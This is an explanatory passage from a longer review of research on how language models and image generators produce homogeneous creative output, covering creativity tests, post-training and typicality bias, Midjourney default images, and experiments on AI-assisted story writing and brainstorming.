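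Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, compared models with people on shorter tasks. They gave three standard verbal creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online, after excluding 12 others who answered suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. For the main comparison they used seven models from seven different companies, so that similarities between models from the same company would not inflate the result. The study's preprint, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives the following mean distances between the answers of different models and between those of different people. Higher figures mean more variety.

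| Test | Task | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | List creative uses for an everyday object, such as a fork | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | Start from a word, such as "snow", and keep writing the next word that comes to mind | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent Association | Name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Taken one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as the people's, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists of unrelated words. Such a list can still score well, because the score depends only on how far apart the ten words are in meaning.

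Wenger and Kenett checked whether the models' answers were similar only in phrasing. They adjusted the instructions until models and people wrote answers of similar length, then compared only the one-word uses. The distances rose to 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people, which shrank the gap by about half. They also found a similar amount of variety between their participants and people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots became common, so hidden AI use by the participants is unlikely to have distorted the result much.

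Next they tried to make the models more varied. In one set of instructions, they asked for answers as novel and bold as possible and promised $200 for the highest score. On the Alternative Uses test, this raised the distance between models from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 for people. Even instructions to be bland and unoriginal raised it slightly, to 0.49.

Raising the temperature had a larger effect, but according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*, the more varied answers soon turned into gibberish that no longer fulfilled the task. Jiang and colleagues also had little success with min-p, a sampling method that blocks very unlikely words so that the temperature can go higher. Even at temperature 2, 61% of the similarity scores between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8.

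These tests involve lists of words and short phrases, which are very different from a description of a future society, and the models date from 2024. But unlike the larger study, the tests provide evidence that people vary more than models when both receive the same instructions.

### Overlapping training data

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Wenger told Dolan that most models learn from huge collections of internet pages, which "functionally means they're all trained on roughly the same data". Many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that they use similar network designs and post-training methods. If two models have learned from the same pages which words tend to follow "time is a", they will assign similar probabilities to "river".

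Models may also be trained on one another's output. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) points out that people post AI-generated text online, where other developers collect it for training. Some developers also deliberately train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. Either way, a phrase about iPhone cases could pass from one company's model to another's. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and AI-generated text as possible explanations, but could not test them because companies keep their training details secret.

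In the preprint, Wenger and Kenett found that five versions of Meta's Llama differed from one another about as much as their seven unrelated models did (mean distances of 0.441 and 0.445), although five models are too few to detect a small difference. If training data depended mainly on each company's choices, the Llama models should have been much more alike than the unrelated ones. According to Dolan's account of the published version, however, models from the same company were more alike.

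Models trained on the same data can also share its gaps. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that written records underrepresent minorities and that models then amplify whatever dominates those records. When asked for a love story about a nurse, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote by default about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even when the opening mentioned a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes made the nurse a woman. The example shows how strong a default can be, but it can't show whether the original training text or later training produced it.

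Web text does not fully explain the similarity. The name Elias, which Hamilton and Mimno found so often, is rare on the web, so something after the initial training must have made it common in the models' answers.

### Post-training

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two models' answers were after each stage of post-training. They used OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open models whose intermediate versions are available. After both models had learned from example answers, the mean distance between their answers was 0.252. After they had learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, it was 0.172, about a third lower. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, reduced it only slightly, to 0.164. Most of the measured convergence therefore came from learning people's preferences between answers. However,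 both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, and models from companies with separate training methods may converge less.

Training on example answers seems to have less predictable effects. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that such training can leave a model's output less or more varied than the texts it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

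The scoring systems that stand in for human raters may also make models' answers more similar. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, then compared the average ratings with scores from six such systems. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people considered about equally good. Some drop is inevitable because any ranking is harder to match when the differences are small. But if a system scores one of two equally good answers higher, training will make that answer more common, even though people had no preference between them.

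### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason why such ties would usually go to the more conventional answer. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to read. Raters may therefore rate familiar answers slightly higher without noticing. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and show that it leads to mode collapse even if the scoring system reproduces the raters' preferences perfectly.

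The argument needs a measure of familiarity. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the original model, before it learned from raters, gives the answer y. That model learned to predict ordinary text, so it gives conventional answers a high probability. The reward for an answer is then its true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, and the number α sets the size of the bonus:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

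Developers don't let a model chase the reward without limit, since it might drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving the answer y, training maximizes the average of the following quantity over the trained model's answers, where β sets the weight of the penalty:

reward(y) − β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

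At the best possible setting, this quantity must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, the model could still improve its average by moving a little probability from the worse answer to the better one. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for log π(y) gives:

log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + reward(y)/β − constant

Replacing the reward with quality plus the bonus adds α/β times log π_ref(y), so that:

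log π(y) = (1 + α/β) · log π_ref(y) + quality(y)/β − constant

Removing the logarithms turns the factor in front into an exponent. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

*Verbalized Sampling* gives this formula. Without the bonus, α is 0 and the exponent is 1, so equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had in the original model. Any positive bonus raises the exponent above 1, which makes the common answers even more likely relative to the rare ones.

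Suppose three answers are equally good and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α/β is 1, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing by that sum gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The rarest answer, though as good as the others, drops from one in ten attempts to about one in 46.

A rare answer can still become the most likely one if it is good enough, but the bonus increases the quality advantage it needs. Without the bonus, the answer at 0.1 needs an advantage of β · log 6 to become as likely as the one at 0.6, because the ratio between them is 6. With an exponent of 2, the ratio becomes 36 and the required advantage doubles to β · log 36.

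The three results match those for gardens, panels and washing at a temperature of 0.5, because squaring probabilities has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the formula, doubling the temperature would undo the bias by returning the exponent for familiarity to 1, but it would also halve quality(y)/β, the term that keeps bad answers rare. Real software also applies the temperature to one token at a time rather than to whole answers. Both points fit Wenger and Kenett's observation that their models became more varied and then incoherent.

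To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with typicality measured using Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

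This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show how much the bias narrows a real model's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer, so 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent. The more typical of two equally correct answers may also be better organized or easier to follow, and raters would then be right to prefer it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because it comes from a tendency that raters share.

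The formula also shows how two models can become more alike. Suppose that a second company's original model gives the same three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Before either model learns from raters, the chance that both give the same answer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 41%. With an exponent of 2 for both models, it rises to 56%. If the second model had started with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so that its most likely answer was different from the first model's, the chance would have fallen from 37% to 31%. The preference for familiar text therefore makes models more similar only when they already have the same most likely answer. Overlapping training data makes this likely.

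### Default images in Midjourney

Image generators can also produce the same picture because they fail to interpret the request. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) studied this in Midjourney. They use the term "default images" for closely similar pictures that come from unrelated requests.

They first wrote 130 requests that a user might plausibly type but that the model probably hadn't learned. These included invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, abbreviations, and words in Finnish and Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. When they sorted the 520 resulting pictures by eye, they found ten recurring images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. The model produced it when given the Tagalog words for child, dog, fire and forest.

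Simonen and colleagues had started all these pictures from the same random noise, which itself makes pictures more alike. They therefore also collected 748,368 pictures that ordinary users had made in Midjourney's public chat channels between July 2022 and March 2025, from 187,092 requests of at most 25 characters. A program grouped pictures with nearly identical embeddings, then discarded every group whose requests shared words or a subject, since two requests for dragons should produce similar pictures. Groups of near-identical pictures for unrelated requests remained, so default images also occur in normal use.

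Simonen and colleagues suggest that a request with no familiar meaning leaves the model with only generic patterns, such as portraits, birds, clouds and trees. They couldn't look inside Midjourney to confirm this. One familiar word is usually enough to make the picture reflect that word's subject, so people who write long, detailed requests in English will rarely see a default image.

This cause differs from typicality bias and probably does little to explain why models produce green cities with drones, because "town" and "2050" are common in any model's training data. It matters more for people who use words that are rare in that data. A request for "pagpag", a Filipino dish of leftovers from rubbish dumps, may produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Someone who wanted to picture a future without pagpag would have to explain the word first.

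### Whether models are becoming more alike

Researchers who compared older and newer models in 2026 reached different conclusions. Patel and colleagues, including Wenger, tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models into nine release periods and compared only models from different providers in the same period. On the Alternative Uses test, the mean distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 Infinity-Chat questions, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

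To prevent providers with many models from dominating the result, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider and period, and the distances declined every time. People averaged 0.74 on the Alternative Uses test in Wenger and Kenett's study, which used the same embedding model with slightly different objects and instructions. On that test, at least, newer models seem to be moving further from the variety of human answers.

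Qiu and colleagues doubt that embeddings of whole answers are the right way to measure how similar models are. They compared five open model families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), using one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. By the usual whole-answer measure, the distance between families shrank by 10%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But when they split the answers into sentences and measured how well each sentence matched one in the other answer, the distance grew by 9.6%.

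Qiu and colleagues also compared both measures with human judgement. Eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Sentence matching was closer to their ratings of similarity in meaning, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two trends can both be true if newer models choose the same general subject more often but fill in different details. For example, two models might both describe a green town in 2050 but give it different residents. The study used fairly small models because it needed at least 30 answers to each question from each model, so the trend may differ for the largest models.

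When different models favor the same subject, their ideas can leave out many others. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of instructions meant to steer models away from obvious solutions, found that ideas from different models remained "heavily oriented toward digital and technological innovation". Some instructions made individual ideas more unusual, but the ideas as a group remained similar. The drones and holographic tablets in the pictures of Iranian schoolgirls reflect a similar focus on technology.

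Qiu and colleagues found a clearer trend within individual models, whose answers to the same question are becoming more alike. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, 17 moved in this direction. Across the 18 current models they tested, two answers to the same question were on average 0.10 apart if they came from the same model and 0.18 apart if they came from different models. Random pairs of answers, mostly to different questions, were on average 0.90 apart. A user who wants a second opinion about the future will therefore get somewhat more variety from asking another company's model than from asking the same one again.

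Some models give more varied answers than others. In Jiang and colleagues' study, one model's answers had an average similarity above 0.9 for 61 of the 100 questions, while another's did for only 23. In the newer test by Schaeffer and colleagues, 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors for time instead of one, and most of these lists came from five of the 15 models. The lists contained nearly all the unusual ideas, and 26 of the 37 things that the models compared time to appeared only there. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river.

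## A short-story experiment: better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether writers given a model's ideas would depart from them enough to keep their stories varied. Some writers received story ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4, while others thought of their own. Readers rated the stories higher when the writers had access to AI ideas, but those stories also resembled one another more. Much of the later research on homogenization starts from this result.

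### How the experiment worked

The 293 writers were ordinary members of an online research panel in Britain. Each first listed ten unrelated nouns for the Divergent Association test, which served as a measure of the writer's creativity. Wenger and Kenett later gave the same test to models. Each writer then had to write a story of exactly eight sentences for readers aged about 15 to 24. The story was about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on a different planet, with the topic chosen at random.

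Writers were also randomly assigned to one of three groups: 95 had no AI, 100 could request one idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Clicking a button sent the model a fixed request to summarize an adventure story on the writer's topic in three sentences. Writers could not change the request, reply to the model or copy its text, and they were free to ignore the idea. In the one-idea group, 82 people asked for an idea. In the five-idea group, 93 did, requesting 2.55 on average.

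Another 600 people rated six stories each on a nine-point scale, without knowing that some writers had used AI. The novelty score averaged their answers on how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, could grow into a book and might interest a publisher.

### Higher ratings, mainly for less creative writers

The means for the group without AI come from the study's preprint, *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023). The other two columns are those means plus the published effects.

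| | No AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (1 to 9) | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.16 |
| Usefulness (1 to 9) | 5.02 | 5.21 | 5.48 |
| Similarity to an AI idea (0 to 100) | 82.85 | 87.14 | 86.96 |
| Similarity to the average of the group's other stories (0 to 100) | 89.96 | 90.83 | 90.68 |

Access to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%, while access to one raised them by 5.4% and 3.7%. These gains were less than half a point, and even the five-idea group stayed below the middle of the novelty scale. Readers also enjoyed the stories in both AI groups more and found more plot twists in them, but didn't find them funnier.

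Most of the benefit went to writers with low scores on the Divergent Association test. When these writers had five ideas to draw on, readers rated their stories 10.7% more novel, 11.5% more useful and up to 26.6% better written. That brought them level with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that the ideas made the best stories better than what creative people could already write.

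### How much more similar the stories became

Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by computing an embedding for each story, taking its cosine similarity to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, and multiplying by 100. These scores are high even for varied stories, because averaging removes much of what is distinctive about each one. The score rose by 0.87 points when writers had access to one AI idea and by 0.72 when they had access to up to five. Neither increase is likely to be due to chance.

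The published paper reports these increases as 10.7% and 8.9%. These are percentages of the range of scores in the group without AI, which spanned 8.10 points from lowest to highest, so a rise of 0.87 points is 10.7%. As a share of the score itself, the rise is about 1%, but that makes the effect look too small, since no group of eight-sentence adventure stories would score anywhere near zero. The change can also be measured as a distance from the group's average, which is 100 minus the score. One AI idea reduced this distance from 10.04 to 9.17, or by about 9%.

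The groups still overlapped heavily. The standard errors in the preprint imply that scores within a group typically varied by about 1.6 points, nearly twice the effect of one idea. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a story from the one-idea group would be closer to its group's average than a story written without AI would be to its own about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the idea had no effect. A reader could not reliably notice that difference in a handful of stories.

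The stories seem to have converged because writers stayed close to the idea they had seen, a tendency psychologists call fixation. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the first idea its writer received. If a writer had not seen an idea, they used a random one that GPT-4 had produced on the same topic. According to the preprint, the stories of the 175 writers who requested ideas scored 87.59 for similarity. Those of the 23 who had access but never used it scored 82.89, almost exactly the same as the group without AI. These 23 chose not to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, but the gap is large and the pattern is what fixation would produce.

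The five-idea group's stories were rated higher than the one-idea group's and were, if anything, slightly less alike. So even within this experiment, a larger gain in quality did not come with a larger loss of variety.

### The social dilemma

Doshi and Hauser argue that their result resembles a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a certain choice whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off if they all make it. Overfishing is a common example. Writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-inspired stories have a reason to use AI more, and as they do, the stories become less varied as a group. Hauser calls this a "classic social dilemma" in Michigan Public's *Research shows AI can boost creativity for some, but at a cost* (2024).

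In an example with invented numbers, ten writers supply stories to the same magazine, and each earns 10 points if nobody uses AI. A writer who uses it gains 2 points for a better story. But each writer who uses it also lowers all ten writers' scores by half a point, because readers lose interest in a magazine full of similar stories.

| What the other nine writers do | One writer's points without AI | One writer's points with AI |
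|---|---|---|
| None of them uses AI | 10 | 11.5 |
| All of them use AI | 5.5 | 7 |

In both rows, a writer gets 1.5 points more by using AI, so all ten writers use it and get 7 points each. If none of them used it, they would each get 10.

The outcome depends on how much sameness harms each writer. If each user took only 0.1 points from every writer, ten users would end up with 11 points each. The magazine would still be less varied, but everybody would be better off and there would be no dilemma. Doshi and Hauser measured a gain in ratings and a rise in similarity, but not how much that rise harms writers or readers. Their experiment therefore supports the private gain and the narrowing, but the claim that the narrowing outweighs the gain is still an assumption.

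The private gain is also less certain than the example suggests. Highly creative writers requested ideas as often as the others but gained little from them. Writers in the AI groups did not rate their own stories any higher, so they would need feedback from readers to learn that the ideas had helped. Readers may react differently once they know about the AI. When Doshi and Hauser told the evaluators which writers had received ideas, the evaluators gave those writers at least 25% less credit for ownership of their stories.

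Novelty also depends on what else people have been reading. Each evaluator saw a random mix of stories from all three groups, whereas subscribers to a magazine whose writers all used AI would see only AI-inspired ones. They might well tire of these, which would reduce each writer's gain from using AI and reward a writer who did something else, so the dilemma could partly correct itself.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether such a reward changes what people write. In the study, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote advertisements for a digital camera, half of each group with help from GPT-5 mini. Some participants could earn a bonus for being among the most original, and others for good technique. Among AI users writing advertisements, the originality bonus made the texts more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The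 story results mostly pointed the same way but were not statistically significant. In both tasks, an originality bonus of this size still left AI users' texts less varied than those of people writing alone.

### Ten personas instead of one request

The ideas given to the AI groups all came from the same request, with only the topic changed. When the science fiction author Annalee Newitz tried the method for Michigan Public's report, the ideas for the open seas kept involving treasure, often with some version of the phrase "the real treasure was". Writers who stay close to similar ideas will produce similar stories.

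Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, therefore kept the story task but changed the source of the ideas. They first gave GPT-4 the original request for an adventure on a different planet 30 times. The resulting plots had an average pairwise similarity of 90.99 out of 100. In one, explorers on a planet of glowing forests befriend aliens and must survive an ancient catastrophe. In another, scientists on a planet of crystal jungles disturb an ancient civilization and must prevent a chain reaction that could destroy it.

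They then used ten persona prompts, which tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. Another OpenAI model had written the personas by combining traits from 14 categories, such as cultural background, favourite literary genre, thinking style and hobbies. One persona, Amina, is a Middle Eastern entrepreneur who likes historical fiction, and another, Raj, is a South Asian scholar who distrusts technology. GPT-4o wrote 30 plots in the style of each persona, 300 in all. The average similarity was 87.41 between plots from the same persona and 82.93 between plots from different personas.

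The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a Caribbean lover of comedy, whose characters crash on a planet made of jelly or chase a floating hotel through a helium storm. The least distinctive was Elena, a North American entrepreneur. Wan and Kalman suggest that her background may resemble what is common in the model's training data.

The persona plots also came from a newer model and a list format, however, which may explain part of the drop from 90.99. GPT-4 wrote the 30 plain plots in separate runs, while GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as a list, with an instruction not to repeat earlier ones. Even so, seven of the ten lists contained at least one pair of plots with a similarity of 100.00.

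The plots also have more in common than their embeddings suggest. Wan and Kalman print two plots for each persona, and for eight of the ten personas, at least one of the two involves a lost or ancient civilization or its ruins. The personas changed the tone and scenery more than this premise.

For the second phase, Wan and Kalman recruited 100 people from the same British panel and excluded three who admitted using other AI tools. The remaining 97 wrote eight-sentence stories about an adventure on another planet. Of these, 32 wrote without AI, 33 could request one plot and 32 could request up to five. The plots were drawn at random from the pool of 300.

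Access to the plots did not make the stories more alike. On the measure that Doshi and Hauser used, similarity was 90.59 without AI, 90.10 with one plot and 90.23 with up to five. Neither difference from the group without AI (−0.49 and −0.36) was statistically significant. In the original experiment, the differences were +0.87 and +0.72.

In a study this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence of no effect, so the range of plausible values is more informative. For access to one plot, the reported figures give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.5 to +0.5, which includes a modest increase in similarity but excludes one as large as the original 0.87. The interval for up to five plots also narrowly excludes the original effect.

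Wan and Kalman also suggest that varied plots may make stories more diverse than people's unaided work. When they compared stories pair by pair, those from the one-plot group were more diverse than the unaided ones. The three groups no longer differed significantly when Wan and Kalman reduced the data to one average per story. They estimate that a reliable test would need about 165 writers and call for a larger replication.

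Their experiment also lacked a group that received plots from the original plain request, so comparing its stories with the homogenized ones means comparing two experiments with different participants, models and mixes of topics. *Epitome* (2025), which presents a platform for social science experiments, reports a Chinese-language replication in which AI assistance made stories more similar, but with only 31 writers across three groups, it is too small to help much.

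The original loss of variety probably came at least partly from how the ideas were generated. Writers who fixate on an idea write stories that resemble it, but those stories resemble one another only if the ideas do. If so, whoever runs a writing tool can protect collective diversity by varying the ideas it offers, through personas or other methods. Individual writers have less control because they see only the ideas it gives them.

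Nobody rated the stories, so the effect on their quality is unknown. The plain request may produce conventional plots that are easy to turn into a good short story, while a planet of sentient gummy bears may be harder to use. An experiment would have to show that the stories keep their higher ratings and stay varied as a group before we could conclude that varied ideas resolve the dilemma.

### Ideas from people and ideas from models

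Variety can also come from the writers. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people for metaphors about experiences such as their most boring class or the worst film they had seen. Some had no help, some saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing, and some wrote their own metaphor and then got help only with explaining it. Seeing AI metaphors made the group's metaphors more alike. Help with the explanation had no detectable effect on the variety of the metaphors, but it made the explanations more uniform in style.

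They also tested personas under harder conditions than Wan and Kalman did. They wrote a persona prompt for each participant from the person's real age, education, native language, politics and other details, then had three models produce metaphors in that role. Every simulated group's metaphors were less varied than those of every human group, including the people who had seen AI metaphors. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working alone. Persona prompts can evidently make a model's ideas more varied without matching the variety of the people it imitates.

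A person may need to contribute only the plan to make AI-written stories more varied without making them less creative. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six steps, from planning and drafting to two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or AI agent at each step. Stories made entirely by AI were more creative but less varied than those made entirely by people. When a person did the planning and AI did everything else, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more varied, and the added variety lasted through the later AI steps. Having a person make the final revisions also added variety but made the stories less creative.

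### What the two story experiments leave out

Unlike Doshi and Hauser or Wan and Kalman, Jo and Raghavan let writers talk to the model, and their results suggest that free prompting reduces the similarity between texts. The model's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people submitted, because people edited the drafts and asked for changes. But on most measures the submitted texts were still more alike than those written without AI, even though the story writers had spent up to five minutes planning on their own before they could use the model. After planning, 91% of the writers asked the model for a complete draft, which may have limited the effect of their plans.

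The two experiments also did not test the effects of long-term use, since each participant wrote only one story. With practice, people might learn to recognize and avoid the model's usual patterns, or they might rely on it more. Jo and Raghavan found that participants with more AI experience kept more of the model's text, which fits the second possibility. But they did not follow anyone over time, and people who like to delegate their writing may simply have gained more experience with AI.

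The experiment also did not ask writers to imagine a future that they or their neighbours might live in. Someone writing a story set on another planet, even centuries from now, has no local knowledge to compare with the model's idea. Someone describing their own town in 2050 knows which streets flood and which families are leaving, so they may reject a generic suggestion. But they may never have pictured the town's future before, and may adopt the first picture they see. A study of imagined futures would need different ratings too, because a story that a publisher would buy may not describe a future that helps a town make decisions.

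## Brainstorming and product design with AI

In a brainstorming session, a group collects many ideas and later discards most of them, so a duplicate adds nothing. Collective diversity therefore matters more in brainstorming than in short stories, where two similar plots can both entertain a reader. Brainstorming experiments also tend to set narrower tasks, such as inventing a toy from two objects, so it is easier to tell when two people have had the same idea.

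### Toys made from a brick and a fan

In 2024, Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung published a series of experiments in which people invented toys, thought of gifts or found new uses for household objects. Each participant submitted one idea. Some used ChatGPT, some searched the web and some had no help. Judges rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative on average. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues repeated the calculations from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (2025) and got the same results.

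In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, of the Wharton business school in Pennsylvania, then used these data to study how much the ideas differed. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from ChatGPT users, 94% shared a concept with another idea in the group, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to *New in Nature*, an announcement from Wharton's Mack Institute, where two of the three work. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that every idea from people who worked without AI was unique.

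The 94% is hard to interpret on its own because the chance of an overlap grows with the size of the group. If people picked at random from 100 equally obvious toys, each person's chance of sharing a toy with another member would be 9% in a group of 10 and 63% in a group of 100. Comparing the result with the unaided group, where nothing overlapped, is more informative, provided the groups were of similar size. Chance also can't plausibly explain why nine people chose the same invented name.

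Across five experiments, Meincke and colleagues made 45 statistical comparisons between ideas produced with ChatGPT and ideas produced in other ways. The ChatGPT ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of the comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop in diversity, perhaps because its task allowed little variety.

The models in these studies are old. Lee and Chung's participants used GPT-3.5. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that the Wharton analysis also covered GPT-4, and that GPT-4's ideas were more diverse than GPT-3.5's but still less diverse than people's "by a lot".

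Some of the convergence may come from the users, who often typed similar requests and had little reason to rework ChatGPT's answers. Prochazka and colleagues checked one of the experiments and found almost no relationship between how long ChatGPT users took and how creative judges found their ideas (a correlation of −0.08). A participant who submitted the first answer with its ready-made name did about as well as one who spent time changing it.

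### Product ideas from students and models

Lee and Chung pointed out in a published reply that they had designed their everyday tasks to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, therefore turned to a business task in which variety is part of the goal. In 2021, before chatbots were common, 50 MBA students had proposed products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. Terwiesch and colleagues drew 200 of these proposals at random and had GPT-4 write another 200. GPT-4 wrote half of its ideas from the instructions the students had received and half from instructions that included six successful ideas from earlier courses.

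College-age Americans then rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 49% when it was given some. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. Ratings of the students' ideas hardly changed when a model rewrote them in GPT-4's style, so more persuasive wording doesn't explain the difference.

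The students' ideas were more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.41 and 0.43 for the two sets from GPT-4. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all 400 ideas to remove differences in writing style. 80 to 90% of the gap remained, so most of it came from differences between the products themselves.

People who manage innovation usually want variety because it raises the chance of finding one outstanding idea. In this case, GPT-4 produced most of the outstanding ideas despite its narrower range. The students' ideas that were least like GPT-4's also tended to attract fewer buyers, so the model was not missing many popular products. This is an argument against treating every loss of variety as a loss of value. But it depends on judging ideas by their appeal to buyers, which suits products better than imagined futures, because people also have to think about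 futures they don't want, such as a flood in their town.

Terwiesch and colleagues then compared models and ways of prompting them. The table shows the average distance between ideas from some of these sources, where higher figures mean more variety.

| Source of the ideas | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.77 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.76 |
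| GPT-4o (August 2024), from long lists | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023), without examples | 0.59 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.45 |

Most of the newer models gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, but o3-mini gave less varied ones, a large share of them desk organizers. The ideas pooled from four models did not differ significantly in variety from the students' ideas, though they were barely more varied than those from GPT-4 Turbo alone.

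The two GPT-4o figures are the most relevant to many people consulting one model. For the higher figure, the model wrote 20 lists of 100 ideas each, and Terwiesch and colleagues drew 100 ideas from them at random. For the lower one, it wrote a single idea in each of 100 separate sessions. When a model writes a list, it can take account of its earlier ideas and write something different, but in a new session it starts again from the same most likely answers. The separate sessions are closer to how the participants who invented toys used ChatGPT, since each consulted it separately and submitted one idea. The same would be true if 100 residents each asked for one picture of their town in 2050.

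This may also help explain why pooling worked so well here, even though Jiang and colleagues, among others, found that different companies' models often give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues collected separate answers to the same question, whereas long lists force each model past its first few ideas, where models probably overlap most.

Starting from a person's idea can also increase variety. When GPT-4o was given a student's idea and asked for a different solution to the same problem, the mean distance rose from 0.68 to 0.74. The students had chosen the problems, so the variety of those problems carried over into the model's solutions. Human plans similarly kept AI-written stories varied in Li and colleagues' experiment.

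### Varied lists that resemble other people's lists

When each participant submits only one idea, researchers can't tell whether the model narrows each person's thinking or gives different people the same varied set of suggestions. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, separated the two by having people write several ideas for each task. They analysed results from 33 people, after excluding three who had not followed the instructions.

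Each person did two tasks with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt with hints such as "Turn it upside down" and "Destroy the most important thing". Participants had eight minutes per task to write as many ideas as they could, preferably ones that nobody else would have. With each tool, they first suggested improvements to a product, either a stuffed animal or a jigsaw puzzle. They then described what would happen if gravity became very weak, or if a fog covered the earth and hid everything but people's feet. These last two tasks are closer to imagining a future than most brainstorming tasks, because participants had to think about how people would live in a changed world.

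Anderson and colleagues measured how far each idea lay from the average embedding of all participants' ideas for the same task. The mean distance was 0.24 with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. The distance from the average of the same person's ideas hardly differed between the tools (0.65 and 0.66). So each person's list was about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards, but the lists of different people were more alike. In an extreme case, ten people who received the same five very different ideas would all have the same varied list.

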